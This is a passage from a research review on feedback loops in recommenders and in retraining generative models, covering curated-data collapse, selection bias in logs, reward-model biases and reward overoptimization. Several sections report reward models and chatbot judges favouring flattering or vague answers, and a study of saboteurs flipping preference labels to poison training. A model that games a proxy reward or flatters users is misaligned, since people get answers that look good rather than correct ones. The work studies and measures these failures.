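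So the stronger result assumes that showing people content that strongly interests them increases that interest. Suppose each showing turns an interest μ into (1 + k)μ. With k = 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. With k = −0.1, it shrinks to 0.35 after ten and keeps shrinking, as it might for someone bored with a topic. The theorem doesn't establish which case is closer to how people behave.

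The recommender affects how fast interests change. Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each of which chose five items out of 100 for a user, 5,000 times. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and a missed click moved it the same amount in the opposite direction. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that knew which items reinforced themselves most, and next fastest under one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Two recommenders that learned from clicks while exploring were slower, and random choice was slowest. Under every recommender except the random one, the user's top interests soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. About half the items had negative amounts, so clicking on them reduced interest. Jiang and colleagues treat interest in these items as also going to extremes, but on average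 it drifts back towards zero, so the theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't cover them.

Exploration can speed up or slow the drift in a user's interests. Adding a little random noise to the recommender that had access to the user's interests sped up the drift, because the noise helped it find items that were more self-reinforcing. More noise slowed the drift, but even purely random recommendations don't stop it, because every item in a fixed catalogue keeps coming up.

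A catalogue that grows fast enough can stop the drift. A system with 100 items that fills five slots at each step must have shown some item at least 50 times after 1,000 steps. To show no item more than ten times, it would need 500 items by then and one new item every two steps afterwards. To keep repeats under any fixed limit, the catalogue must grow at least in proportion to time. In the simulation, growth at that rate stopped the drift for both exploring recommenders. Under the two all-knowing ones, faster growth slowed the drift, but interests still became extreme at every rate tested.

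This risk may also apply to language models, even though they hardly ever write the same reply twice. If the items are categories such as a flattering tone or a conspiratorial angle, the pool is small and fixed, and one category can recur in every reply.

### Recommenders that retrain on their own results

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates the opposite case, where tastes never change and only the recommender learns. Each simulated community had 100 users and gained ten new items at every step. After ten steps with random recommendations, the recommender retrained at each of the next 90 steps on everything the users had chosen. In a comparison run, it trained only once.

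Chaney and colleagues measured how much each user's history overlapped with that of the most similar user, and compared it with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When a recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it kept rising for every recommender except a random one, without a matching gain in value for users. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose histories had become most like that of their most similar user.

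The result depends on how users choose. At each step, a user multiplies their own estimate of each item's value by a factor that falls with the item's position in the list, then picks the item with the highest product among those they haven't already chosen. The tenth item has to look 6.3 times as valuable as the first to be chosen over it. If position had no effect, users would choose entirely by their own estimates, and the recommender would make no difference.

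The result also depends on which users count as similar. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) repeated the simulation but at first paired users by their true tastes, whereas the original paired them by the recommender's current estimate of their tastes, which changes at every retraining. This changed one line of code among hundreds, and two of the recommenders now made users less alike than the ideal one did. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the replication, which *T-RECS* (2021) also describes, used 400 runs per recommender, compared with ten in the original. Chaney and colleagues had also paired users at random, which avoids the problem, and again every recommender except the random one made histories more alike than the ideal one did. Their finding about the whole population is therefore more reliable than their finding about similar users.

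*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts its simulation from the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each simulated user takes an item from the recommender's list with a set probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender retrains on the resulting choices at regular intervals.

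At any fixed adoption rate, each user's variety fell over time, with every recommender and in both datasets. But users with a high adoption rate could still end the simulation with more varied histories than users with a low one, which can make recommendations appear to increase variety. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), from the same team a few months earlier, reported that the feedback loop increased individual variety while concentrating total demand on fewer products. In the 2026 paper, concentration was common but varied with the recommender and the market.

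This result also depends on how the simulated users behave. When they choose independently, 80% of their options are items that are already popular or that they have bought before. Almost any recommender will seem to add variety by comparison, and some of the narrowing over time could come from the users' own reliance on familiar and popular items.

Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, made a more extreme assumption with film ratings from MovieLens. Their simulated users watch every recommended film and give it exactly the rating that the recommender predicted. The average distance between a user's films, measured by their content, fell from 6.75 to 6.30 in ten rounds. The recommender is training on its own predictions, so no new information about taste enters the loop. This is unrealistic for a film audience but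 close to what happens when developers train a generative model on its own output.

### Retraining a model on the outputs that people pick

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns only from pictures that users chose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives what happens when models are repeatedly retrained on outputs selected this way.

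In each round the current model, with distribution p_t, generates K candidates. A person picks one, and the chance of picking candidate x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K, where r is a fixed reward. With two candidates this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers then train the next model on the picks. If it learns their distribution perfectly,

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is the average of K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over K − 1 other samples). H is always less than K, and as K grows the update approaches

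p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / E_t[e^r]

where E_t is the average over the current model's outputs. After t rounds each output has its original probability times e^(t × r(x)), rescaled so that the total is 1. This is the formula for idealised reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. The penalty for leaving the starting model gets weaker every round, although nobody decided to weaken it.

If a model writes in two equally common styles whose scores differ by 0.5, the favoured style makes up 62% of the output after one round of selection and retraining, 92% after five rounds, and about 99.3% after ten. Repeated selection therefore almost eliminates the other style, even though the preference would be barely noticeable in a single comparison.

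The proof that the reward rises is short when K is large. The next model's average of e^r is

E_(t+1)[e^r] = E_t[e^(2r)] / E_t[e^r] = E_t[e^r] + Var_t[e^r] / E_t[e^r]

The last term can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it rises more when the scores vary more. In the example, e^r is 1 for one style and 1.65 for the other. The average starts at 1.32 with a variance of 0.105, so it rises by 0.105 / 1.32 ≈ 0.08, to 1.40. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar inequality for any K of at least 2.

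If the reward has a maximum, the increases in its average must add up to a finite amount, so the variance that drives them must shrink to zero, leaving outputs that all score about the same. That score is the highest the original model could reach, because each round raises the share of top-scoring outputs. Outputs tied for the top score keep their relative proportions, while the share of all other outputs shrinks to zero.

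What rises is whatever reward guided the picking. If people pick confident answers over correct ones, the theorem guarantees more confidence.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on simple point clouds and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model ended up generating only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. This reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the class proportions still became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. None of these tests used text.

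Retraining could also cause such a collapse without selection. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes language models collapsing, in the limit, to a single outcome when retrained only on their own output. To show that the scorer caused a collapse, an experiment therefore needs a second loop that picks its training data at random.

### How a loop lifts the one-round limit

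One round of best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely. If developers retrain the model on the winners, the next round can multiply the new probability by up to N again, so five rounds of best-of-16 can make a response up to 16^5 = 1,048,576 times as likely. With perfect retraining and no ties, those five rounds give the same distribution as one round of best-of-1,048,576 from the original model, because each winner has beaten 15 others, each of which had beaten 15 in the round before, and so on.

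This matters most for a scorer that is good except for rare, huge errors. In the earlier example, the scorer had a glitch on one response per thousand, and best-of-16 gave an expected quality of 1.74. A second round on the retrained model is equivalent to best-of-256 and raises expected quality to about 2.2. A third is equivalent to best-of-4,096 and lowers it to about 0.06, because nearly every winner is now a glitch. A developer who checked quality after two rounds would see an improvement and have good reason to run the third.

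Real loops will usually fall short of the ceiling. A response that the original model writes once in a million times can't be selected until it appears in a sample, and even then an imperfectly trained model may fail to reproduce it.

### Mixing in real data

Developers can hold the model in place by adding a fixed set of reference data, such as human writing, to every round of training. Let s be the share of each round's training data that comes from selected outputs. The update becomes

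p_(t+1)(x) = (1 − s) × p_ref(x) + s × p_t(x) × H(x)

The table follows the two styles under four versions of the loop. The reference data contain both styles equally.

| Share of the favoured style | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many candidates, no reference data | 62% | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| Two candidates, no reference data | 56% | 62% | 78% | 93% |
| Many candidates, 10% reference data | 61% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
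| Many candidates, 50% reference data | 56% | 59% | 61% | 61% |

Choosing from only two candidates delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Reference data changes the end point. When half the data is fixed, the favoured style never exceeds 61%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model which starts from the reference distribution keeps a higher average of e^r than that distribution. They also prove that the model's distance from the reference distribution stays bounded if s is below 1/K, because selection multiplies an output's probability by at most K and only a share s of the result carries over to the next model. With K = 4 and s = 20%, no output ever becomes more than four times as likely as in the reference data. With 16 candidates, the guarantee holds only if less than about 6% of the data is selected. Less reference data may well be enough in practice. With a third of the data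 selected, the picture model kept its ten classes roughly equal while its average reward rose and levelled off.

### Pickers who disagree

So far everyone who picks has shared one reward. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of the picks follow another reward, q, which might come from people hired to sabotage a rival's model. With many candidates, the change in the average of e^r over one round is

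(1 − φ) × Var[e^r] / E[e^r] + φ × Cov[e^r, e^q] / E[e^q]

If the two rewards tend to favour the same outputs, the covariance is positive and the genuine users' reward still rises. If they conflict, the second term is negative and may outweigh the first. The formula does not assume malice, so it applies equally to careless raters and to honest ones with unusual tastes.

Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. They prove a lower limit on reward here, so a negative covariance removes the guarantee but does not prove that reward must fall. Their experiments on artificial and real datasets mainly test methods for choosing which preference labels a saboteur should flip, and the methods worked.

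Conflicting rewards can also be useful. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) propose alternating at random between two such rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for creativity. They prove that the model can then keep producing two groups of high-scoring outputs indefinitely, without any real data. When each reward gives almost no support to the other's favourites, each group's share of the outputs approaches the fraction of the time that the pipeline uses its reward.

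Alternating between conflicting rewards can fail to preserve both styles when the preferences are mild, even though mild preferences seem the least dangerous. Suppose one reward favours style A by 0.5, the other favours style B by 0.5, and the pipeline uses A's reward 70% of the time. Once B is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 0.7 × e^(−0.5) + 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.92, so B dies out. If both gaps are 3 instead, B survives and the styles settle at 72% A and 28% B.

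The proof also assumes that everything outside the two favoured groups loses share in every round, which rules out a compromise that both sides like fairly well. Falahati and colleagues illustrate the theory by comparing alternation with a single reward on points drawn from two clusters. Even when alternation works, it preserves only two kinds of near-best output, much less variety than the original model had.

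### Both loops at once

In all these models of retraining, the rewards are fixed from outside and only the generator learns. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets the pickers' tastes drift towards whatever the generator currently produces, so the tastes and the generator influence each other.

With fixed tastes and a single reward, the highest-scoring output wins, however rare it was at the start. Drifting tastes let any output with distinctive features win if it starts far enough ahead, because people come to prefer it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their proof covers only cases where the eventual winner already makes up more than half of the output and tastes are close to it, so it doesn't show that a small early lead is enough.

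In their main experiment, the share of aeroplanes in a picture model's output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred aeroplanes. When users preferred cats, the output moved towards cats. Ferbach and colleagues' model also collapsed to aeroplanes with tastes held fixed, so this outcome alone is weak evidence that changing tastes matter. Wei and colleagues found that how fast tastes adapted made little difference to the lock-in. They report that an experiment on news text with GPT-2, an early language model, also agreed with the theory.

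With enough reference data, the process again reaches a single end point, wherever the model and the tastes began. At the main experiment's settings, the theorem's condition would require selected outputs to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. Yet when selected outputs made up 10% of the data, the ten classes stayed nearly equal. At 50%, the four classes that the researchers wanted to protect had 6–8% each, compared with 10% in an even split.

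### What simulation cannot show about deployed systems

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome. Winecoff and colleagues compare recommender simulations to Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which one simple preference about neighbours is enough to segregate a city. Schelling's model is valuable even though it doesn't resemble any real city, but we can't use it to measure how much of Chicago's segregation came from that preference.

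According to *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), success in simulation does not justify claiming success with real users, but failure in simulation is strong evidence against a system. That is reasonable for testing a new algorithm, since a recommender that can't serve simple artificial users will probably not serve real ones. It is less convincing for feedback loops, where an assumption about users can produce the failure by itself. In the linear version of Jiang and colleagues' model, changing k from 0.1 to −0.1 replaces runaway interest with boredom. No simulation can measure k, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest is hidden and that studying its drift would need a good proxy.

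The theory of retraining depends less on psychology. If people or a scorer keep picking by the same reward and each new model faithfully learns the picks, it follows mathematically that outputs will become more concentrated. The doubtful assumptions are about engineering: whether developers train on selected outputs at all (as the chatbot company Chai has planned to), how much other data they add, and whether they keep the same scorer from round to round. A developer could check these assumptions using training records and samples from successive models. Testing whether a chatbot changes its users' tastes would require following the users and a comparison group who saw something else.

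## Evidence from logs and preference datasets: learning only from what was shown

In a simulation, the researcher sets the users' tastes and can check what the recommender missed. A company has only its logs, which record how users reacted to what the system showed. Those reactions are also an uneven sample, because users choose which items to rate and click more on items near the top of the page. A model trained as if the logs were a fair sample will give wrong estimates of what users want, and more data of the same kind won't correct the bias.

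### Ratings that are missing for a reason

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Marlin and colleagues asked users to rate randomly chosen items and compared the results with ratings of items that users had picked themselves. When users chose what to rate, they mostly rated items they liked, and they were more likely to rate very good or very bad items than middling ones. Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

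In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues showed how badly selectively observed ratings can distort an evaluation. They took film ratings from MovieLens, filled in the gaps with a model so that every "true" rating was known, and then revealed 5% of them, with high ratings much more likely to be revealed. They compared several flawed predictors. One was correct except that it gave five stars to some films with a true rating of one. Another was correct except that it gave five stars to the same number of films with a true rating of four. Across all ratings, the first had an average error of 0.102 stars, about four times the second's 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, the first's error appeared to be 0.011 and the second's 0.173, so a company relying on its logs would have chosen the predictor that overrated the worst films.

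The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each recorded rating by 1 divided by its propensity, the probability that it gets recorded. Suppose 100 people hear a song. Twenty would give it five stars and 80 would give it one, so the true average is 1.8. Half of those who love it leave a rating, but only 5% of those who dislike it do. The log then contains ten fives and four ones, which average 3.9. Weighting counts each five as two people (1 / 0.5) and each one as 20 people (1 / 0.05). This restores the 20 fives and 80 ones, so the weighted average is 1.8.

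The corrected estimate is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample. Each one-star rating now counts for 20 people, so a single extra one-star rating moves the estimate by 0.2. Engineers often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. The method also works only if every propensity is above zero. If nobody who dislikes the song ever rates it, the log contains only five-star ratings, so there are no low ratings to weight up.

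Testing the correction on real people requires ratings of randomly assigned items. Yahoo's R3 dataset has more than 300,000 ratings that 15,400 users gave to songs they chose, plus a test set in which 5,400 users each rated ten songs picked at random. Schnabel and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the self-chosen ratings with and without weights. On the random songs, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. They also asked 290 people to shop for a coat in a mock online store with 300 coats, and then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. In this experiment, weighting cut the error only from 1.202 to 1.093.

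The difference may be largely due to how they estimated the propensities. For the songs, where the error fell by 48%, they used 5% of the random ratings to learn how common each score really was, information the unweighted model wasn't given. For the coats, where the error fell by 9%, they used only facts about the shoppers and the coats, such as age group and colour. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a small random sample seems worth having.

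### Clicks and position

Nobody clicks on a search result they haven't looked at. The simplest model of this is

P(click) = P(user looks at position k) × P(result is relevant)

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, measured how attention falls with position on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the one at a randomly chosen position, down to the 21st. Because the same results appeared both at the top and further down, the change in their click rate reflected position, not quality. They estimated that attention at the lowest position was about 12% of its level at the top, so a click there should count about eight times as much as a click on the top result.

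They trained one ranker with these weights and another without, then mixed the two rankers' results on the live site and compared how often users clicked each ranker's results. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. In their simulations, the unweighted ranker barely improved however many clicks they added, because extra data reduces random error but not bias. The weights didn't have to be exact. Overestimating the attention that low positions get did little harm, but underestimating it could be damaging because it inflated the largest weights.

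Swapping results makes the page worse for some users, so YouTube's engineers looked for a way to avoid it. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a ranker with a small separate component that learns the selection bias alongside the main network. In the simplest models of this type, the chance of a click is

σ(relevance of the item + effect of its position)

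and engineers drop the position term when they rank. Kumthekar and colleagues report that their techniques, which also included new ways of balancing several objectives, can substantially improve recommendations.

This approach relies on items changing position. If a video always appears in first place, the model can credit its clicks to the video or to the position, and both explanations fit the log equally well. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) investigates why such models get worse as the ranker that produced the clicks gets better. One possible reason is that this ranker rarely moves an item. The paper finds that a strong ranker's logs do no harm if the model describes users' behaviour correctly. But if the description is wrong and its errors correlate with where the ranker placed items, the logs can make those errors worse.

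### Items that the first stage never passes on

Weighting can make up for an item's low position, but it can't recover feedback on an item that was never shown. In a two-stage recommender, an item's propensity is the chance that the system uses a candidate generator that offers it, times the chance that the ranker then picks it. Suppose a site used its generator for obscure films 10% of the time, and the ranker then showed a particular film 20% of the time. The film's propensity is 2%, so engineers evaluating a new system that always shows it would have to weight each logged reaction by 50. If no generator ever offered the film, its propensity is zero and there are no reactions to weight.

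*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing between two-stage recommenders using old logs. The rule estimates each recommender's value and subtracts a penalty proportional to the average squared weight the estimate would need (50 in the example). This is another form of pessimism, and it counts the uncertainty of both stages together.

Chapagain tried the rule on artificial logs built from the MovieLens 1M film ratings, with four candidate generators. The recommenders with the highest estimated values, 0.89 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, made about 65% of their choices where the log could contain no feedback. CASP picked recommenders that made almost no such choices and had an average estimated value of 0.83. The higher estimates depended mostly on a model's predictions for films the logging system would never have shown.

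Those guesses might still have been right. MovieLens doesn't record what users were shown, so Chapagain had to invent the logging system and presents the test as an illustration. In the simulations, where the true values were known, the cautious rule did slightly worse on average than taking the highest estimate (0.715 against 0.718). The penalty makes the estimate more trustworthy, but we still don't know whether the excluded items were good.

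### The disappointing test on Baidu's search logs

The Chinese search company Baidu released the largest public dataset for testing these corrections. It contains clicks from more than 1.2 billion search sessions and expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries, so researchers can train a ranker on the clicks and compare its rankings with the experts' ratings.

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) estimated position bias in four ways on a sample of about 1.8 million sessions. The estimates were similar, and all indicated strong bias. Correcting for it made models better at predicting clicks, but judged against the experts' ratings, the resulting rankings improved only slightly or not at all.

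They also trained language models from scratch to rank documents. The scores below are higher when a ranker puts relevant documents near the top of the first ten. A random order scores about 6.7.

| How the model learned from clicks | Correction for position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | None | 7.25 |
| One document at a time | Separate position component | 7.46 |
| One document at a time | Inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 |
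| Whole results page at once | None | 8.48 |
| Whole results page at once | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 |
| Whole results page at once | Weights learned during training | 7.80 |

The best model trained on clicks used no correction, and one of the weighted models did worse than a random order. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, beat all the click-trained models.

Hager and colleagues discuss several explanations without settling on one. Users and experts may disagree about what is relevant, which would explain why the models got better at predicting clicks but not at matching the experts' ratings. Such disagreement would also reconcile the Baidu result with the live test by Joachims and colleagues, who judged success by clicks. The models may also have failed to improve on the expert ratings because they learned from the ten results on the first page, whereas the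 experts also rated documents drawn from the top thousand candidates. Correcting for position among those ten results does not supply the missing data on the other 990. Another possible reason is that only 13% of the queries that the experts rated appeared in the training sample.

This evidence comes from one search engine, and the corrections addressed only position bias. But the standard corrections hardly helped even under good conditions, with a strong, well-measured bias and millions of sessions. Developers who find a similar bias in a reward model's training data shouldn't assume that reweighting will remove it.

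### Where comparison data could have the same gap

Developers collect comparisons for a reward model from the language models they have at the time, then use the reward model to score the output of newer ones. The training data may therefore contain no feedback on the kind of answer a newer chatbot writes, just as Baidu's rankers had no clicks on documents below the first page.

Annotators comparing two answers may also favour the one they read first, much as searchers favour the top result. This is easier to deal with than position bias in search, where the engine ranks results by predicted quality, so position and quality are correlated in the logs. A developer can shuffle the two answers at random, and then a habit of picking the first one makes the labels noisier without favouring any particular kind of answer. The habit biases the labels only if the order is related to some difference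 between the answers, for instance if the newer model's answer always comes first.

All this makes selection bias in preference data plausible. To show that it happens, researchers have to find errors in reward models and trace them to what the training pairs lacked.

### What reward models learn from their training pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on five features of chatbot prose: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions with pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

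The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. They disagreed more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, and least often on formatting, at about 15%. They chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred the lists too.

The pairs were designed to remove nearly every other difference between good and bad answers, so the reward models' two-fifths error rate doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary comparisons. The human majority is also a rough standard, with only 100 pairs per feature and three judges per pair.

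To find the source of the errors, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers had a structured format, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn mild patterns like these into strong preferences. On the constructed pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

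The Bradley-Terry formula suggests how a slight preference could become a strong one. If annotators choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, that answer leads by only 0.18 points. But best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring answer, so if two answers are otherwise equal, it would choose the one with jargon every time.

The results for jargon also hint that the training data lack some useful comparisons. Annotators of the training data tended to prefer jargon, but people who judged the controlled pairs liked it less. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany expertise or detail that people value. If few training pairs differ only in jargon, a reward model can fit the annotators' choices by rewarding the jargon itself.

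Bharadwaj and colleagues added the missing kind of pair by taking comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, rewriting the losing answer to include it, and keeping the original winner. After further training on these pairs, the reward model's rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 for formatting and 3.8 for flattery. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

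The experiment shows that the choice of training pairs affects these errors, but it is weaker evidence that missing feedback caused them. In every new pair, the answer with the feature was the rejected one, so the reward models learned to penalize the feature whether or not people disliked it. The rise in disagreement over formatting fits this, because people often prefer a list. A cleaner test would have annotators judge the new pairs, then compare training on those pairs with training on the same number of ordinary ones.

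### Sensitivity to particular models' styles

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked in reward models' scores for a trace of the language models whose outputs fill preference datasets. They took 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts. For each response, they measured how likely each of ten language models would have been to write it, compared with the other nine. They then checked whether five reward models gave higher or lower scores to responses typical of one model in particular.

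All five reward models were sensitive to the styles of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. By the researchers' rough measure, a single language model's style accounts for 4–16% of the variation in how the reward models rank responses. The newest reward models were about as sensitive as an old one.

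Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the models that wrote their training data, and note that the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families appear heavily in public preference datasets. Their test doesn't establish that the training data is the cause. Some language models may write better answers than others, and a reward model that judged only quality would then also favour responses resembling theirs. To find out, researchers would have to train reward models on comparisons from different sets of language models and see whether the favoured styles change.

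They also found that when a text listed several possible answers, the reward models' results varied by 2–28% depending on where the correct one appeared. This effect concerns the order of options within a single text, not the order in which an annotator reads two responses, so it isn't evidence that reward models inherit annotators' reading habits.

Curating preference data to remove a bias towards length can create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues gave the reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem alongside a correct one, which was either of similar length or padded to nearly three times as long. An older reward model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised it, so they chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. The reward models also gave lower scores to correct answers that began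 with an expression of uncertainty, which reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

### Rejected candidates and live feedback

Developers of language models can fill gaps in their data far more easily than YouTube can. YouTube can learn about a rejected video only by showing it to a viewer who came to watch something good. A developer using best-of-16 already has the 15 rejected responses and can send a random sample to annotators without affecting any user. The annotation is cheap. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid a dollar per judgement for four of their five features, so three judgements on each of 100 pairs cost about $300. The developer also sets each response's chance of being selected, whereas Joachims and colleagues had to alter live search results for a week to estimate the equivalent probabilities.

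Annotators still can't judge what the base model never writes, so poor coverage remains a problem. Their tastes may also differ from the users'. Replacing them with a chatbot would be cheaper still but would introduce other errors. Three commercial chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

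Feedback from users of a live chatbot, like clicks, covers only what was shown. Someone who gives a reply a thumbs-up has seen only that reply, and such reactions can be sparse, as with the Love reactions that Meta collected. The gap widens quickly as selection gets stronger. Best-of-N shows a response from the bottom half of the base model's output, by score, only if all N samples fall in that half, which has probability 0.5^N. At N = 4, this happens in one reply out of 16, and giving each reaction to those replies a weight of 8 would restore the bottom half to its share of the base model's output. At N = 16, it happens once in 65,536 replies, so about 15 of a million rated replies would come from the bottom half, and each reaction to them would need a weight of 32,768.

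A threshold filter leaves an even bigger gap in the data, because users never see the responses it discards. Those responses have a propensity of zero, like the film that no generator offered. If the filter wrongly blocks a useful kind of medical answer, users' ratings will include no praise for such answers, however many the developer collects.

With best-of-N, the developer could show a randomly chosen candidate in 1% of conversations. About 5,000 of every million rated replies would then come from the bottom half of the reward model's ranking, enough to check whether those replies were in fact worse. Recommender companies have tested this kind of exploration on live users. Showing users the responses that a safety filter has blocked would defeat the filter's purpose, so the developer would have to rely on annotators for those.

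## Laboratory tests of selecting outputs with a reward model

Annotators can judge a sample of the responses that a filter rejects, but not thousands of candidates for every prompt. To measure how best-of-1,000 selection affects quality, researchers therefore score every candidate automatically, using either a second, larger reward model or the answer key to a set of test questions.

### A large reward model in place of people

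*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for tests of the first kind. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then selected responses with a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

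As selection got stronger, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected responses and the base model's, which for best-of-N is

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

with natural logarithms. This gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score over an unselected response followed

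gain = d × (α − β × d)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the damage builds up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000.

The table applies the formula to two hypothetical reward models, whose gains peak at 16 and 1,000 responses. Each figure is a share of that model's own peak gain.

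| Responses drawn | Peak at 16 | Peak at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 55% |
| 16 | 100% | 80% |
| 100 | 84% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 10,000 | −24% | 97% |

Drawing ten times too many responses does little harm with the better reward model, but with the worse one, selecting from more than about 4,200 responses gives worse results than not selecting at all.

Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the proxies were limited by the amount of feedback, not by training time. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked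 at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors more selection always helps a little. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unusual responses. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This resembles selection bias, since random pairs of responses rarely include the kind that best-of-1,000 returns. But Gao and colleagues offer this explanation as an interpretation, and they didn't test whether comparisons of extreme responses would remove the fall.

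### Comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used their proxies for reinforcement learning, where the gain followed a slightly different curve:

gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach its peak and to pass it. Best-of-N only searches near the base model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't be applied to the other.

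Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy's score. Reinforcement learning had to raise the proxy's score further for the same early gain in gold score, but it reached a higher peak gold score. Best-of-N tests are therefore good evidence that a reward model will also fail under training, but weaker evidence about when it will fail.

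Adding a KL penalty to the training didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their formula suggests that fresh feedback would help more. If developers split the training into k stages of equal distance and retrained the reward model on new human judgements for each stage, the final gold score would be β × d × log k higher than with a single stage. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and did not test it.

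### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of dataset size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one and test it on much newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, and had a language model write 600 responses to each. They paired these responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. To test the proxies, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the N at which the gold score was highest.

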